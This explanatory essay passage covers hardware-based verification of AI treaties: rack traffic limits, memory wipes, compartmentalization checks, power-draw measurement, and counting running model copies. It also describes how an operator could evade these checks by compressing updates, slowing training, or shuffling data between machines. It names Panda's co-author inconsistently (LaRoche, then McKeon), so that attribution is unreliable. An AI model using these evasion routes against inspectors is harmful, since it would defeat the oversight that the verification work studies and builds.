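Inspectors could catch some secret training by replay, because a record falsely labeled as a permitted model's answer would not match the replayed output. Replay would miss training that stayed inside the building and produced no recorded output. Several proposals would make such training slow or impossible without requiring inspectors to read anyone's code.

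One option is to limit the data that can leave a rack. When many racks train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights, while a rack serving customers mostly sends text. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the fast network that links racks during training. Inspectors would also have to limit the slower network that remains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* credits Scher and Thiergart with exploring how outside network equipment could enforce such limits.

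At a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack, a one-terabyte update to a model (a trillion weights at one byte each) would take about 28 hours to send. The limit would have little effect on a text service and would reveal almost nothing, because the equipment measures only the volume of data. Services that handle video would need a higher limit.

Researchers have found ways to train with fewer and smaller updates, which weakens this kind of limit. If an operator could compress each update a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. How well such methods work for the largest models is uncertain, so a limit that looked safe when the parties signed might not stay safe.

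Inspectors could also have the operator periodically wipe each rack's memory and reload only permitted models. Secret training would then lose any progress stored in the rack. To prove the wipe, the operator fills the memory with data calculated from a number the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations, with a short deadline for each reply. A rack that still held a secret model would not have room for all the data, so some replies would be missing or late.

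The operator might try to recalculate missing data when asked. *Memory Wipes*, a report by Amodo Design, an engineering company working on AI verification, describes how to make this too slow. Each piece of data is a hash of earlier pieces, so nobody can produce it without first producing those. The company's processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply, but recovering a missing piece takes at least 65,536. Inspectors can rely on this margin only if they know how fast the operator's hardware is.

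The company first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 accelerators and used them to estimate that the method would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, not counting disks. A one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, so a system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than a day.

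A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of a rack's working time, which an operator might accept, but a daily 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work. Amodo Design is therefore considering data centres that keep the disks away from the accelerators. It has not yet wiped a full rack, but expects that less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) would remain unwiped. It corrected an earlier calculation that left out part of the security requirement.

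Everything connected to the rack, including network switches, which also have memory, would have to be wiped at the same moment. Otherwise the operator could move the secret data to a neighbouring machine and back. But a wipe exposes almost nothing, because inspectors see only the data they asked the operator to create.

Wipes and traffic limits work better together than separately. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second can send out 864 gigabytes in a day, so with a daily wipe, it could not send out a one-terabyte update before the rest was erased.

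In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a different test, which they call compartmentalization. The operator must divide its recorded traffic into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Every job must start from the same frozen model and code. An answer to a customer fits these limits easily, since even a million tokens of input are only about 2 megabytes.

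Training does not fit in the 2-megabyte input. A run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much. Dividing the run into small steps doesn't help, because each step needs the weights produced by the previous one. For a very large model, the weights and the other data that training has to carry forward can take up 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the input.

The operator could run this check on its own machines and show inspectors only hashes, sizes and the amount of computing used, which would expose much less than ordinary replay. The check would still need recorded traffic and repeatable results. Since inspectors could not see which program the machines ran, they would also need other evidence that the frozen model was permitted.

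Physical measurements could provide a separate check. Baker and colleagues point out that a site hiding training might run its declared work unnecessarily slowly, or its chips might draw more power than that work required. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an attempt to check declared work by measuring the electric current that an H200 draws. A state might try to evade such a test by running its training at half speed to make it look like inference, and Scher and Thiergart think it might consider the delay worthwhile.

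Even a perfect check that a site runs only inference would leave a gap, because developers now use inference for part of training. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer then trains it on the results. An inference-only site could therefore produce training material for a secret site.

### Checking that no more than N copies run

None of these proposals directly counts copies. Even if replay confirms that every sampled answer came from a permitted model, the operator could have used 1,000 copies or 5,000 to produce the answers.

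The closest method to counting copies relies on rounding differences. Cankaya found that adding conversations to a batch usually changed the last digits of the others' results, because batch size affects the order of additions and therefore the rounding. If an operator reported 32 conversations in a batch but ran 40, a replay with 32 would often fail to match the original results. This could expose unreported conversations on a copy the inspectors already knew about, but not a second copy on other accelerators, because that copy would not affect the first one's results.

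The signal also has gaps. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and batch size no longer affected the results when the model was reading a text of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software like *Detent*, which makes replay easier, would remove the signal completely and make this kind of counting impossible. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require operators to use software that preserves the signal.

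Recorded traffic can establish only a minimum number of copies, but checking a treaty limit requires a maximum. If one copy can produce at most 2,000 tokens a second and a site sends out 10 million a second, the site must be running at least 5,000 copies. It might have another 5,000 sitting idle, or working for hours on problems and sending out only short answers.

Memory challenges could in principle establish a maximum number of copies. Suppose the site with 19,200 terabytes of memory declares 5,000 one-terabyte copies and 5,000 terabytes of working memory. Inspectors could require it to fill the other 9,200 terabytes with data they supply and then test random locations, as in a wipe. If the site passed, it would have room for another copy only in its working memory. But the filled memory could not be used for anything else while the limit applied, and the operator could reload copies within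 minutes of the test. The system overview treats memory challenges as optional and states that there is no known demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

Removing the spare accelerators would be simpler. A treaty meant to cap this site at 240,000 conversations could allow it 50,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, without limiting or counting the copies loaded at any moment.

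### The objection that models are easy to copy

Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, criticised the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. According to a Russian translation, Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that states can track and account for nuclear material far better than AI's components. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary, explains that this is because people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. They also note that private companies build most AI, and build it faster than governments can regulate them.

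This is a convincing argument against tracking models. An inspector can discover that a kilogram of plutonium has been stolen by weighing the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of model weights would not reveal the theft. A thief with one copy could also make thousands more.

A model file does nothing until it runs, and running it takes hardware that can't be copied like a file. A thousand stolen copies are no more dangerous than one if the thief has only enough accelerators to run one. A limit on running copies can therefore take the form of a limit on accelerators, which Baker and colleagues propose tracking from the factory to their destruction by checking random samples. Accelerators would then be the counterpart of plutonium in the nuclear comparison.

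This reply works best for very large models. An undeclared site with 100 accelerators of the kind in the example could hold at most 19 copies of the one-terabyte model. With half the memory kept free, it could hold nine copies of that model or 96 of the 100-gigabyte model. The limit would not apply to a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The reply also assumes that inspectors know where nearly all the accelerators are, which the estimates of smuggled chips make doubtful.

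In the September article, Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. Better hardware would not remove such obstacles. Replay, for example, already takes little enough computing to be practical, but a state would have to let a rival's equipment handle its best model and its citizens' conversations, in a room that both sides had agreed was sealed.
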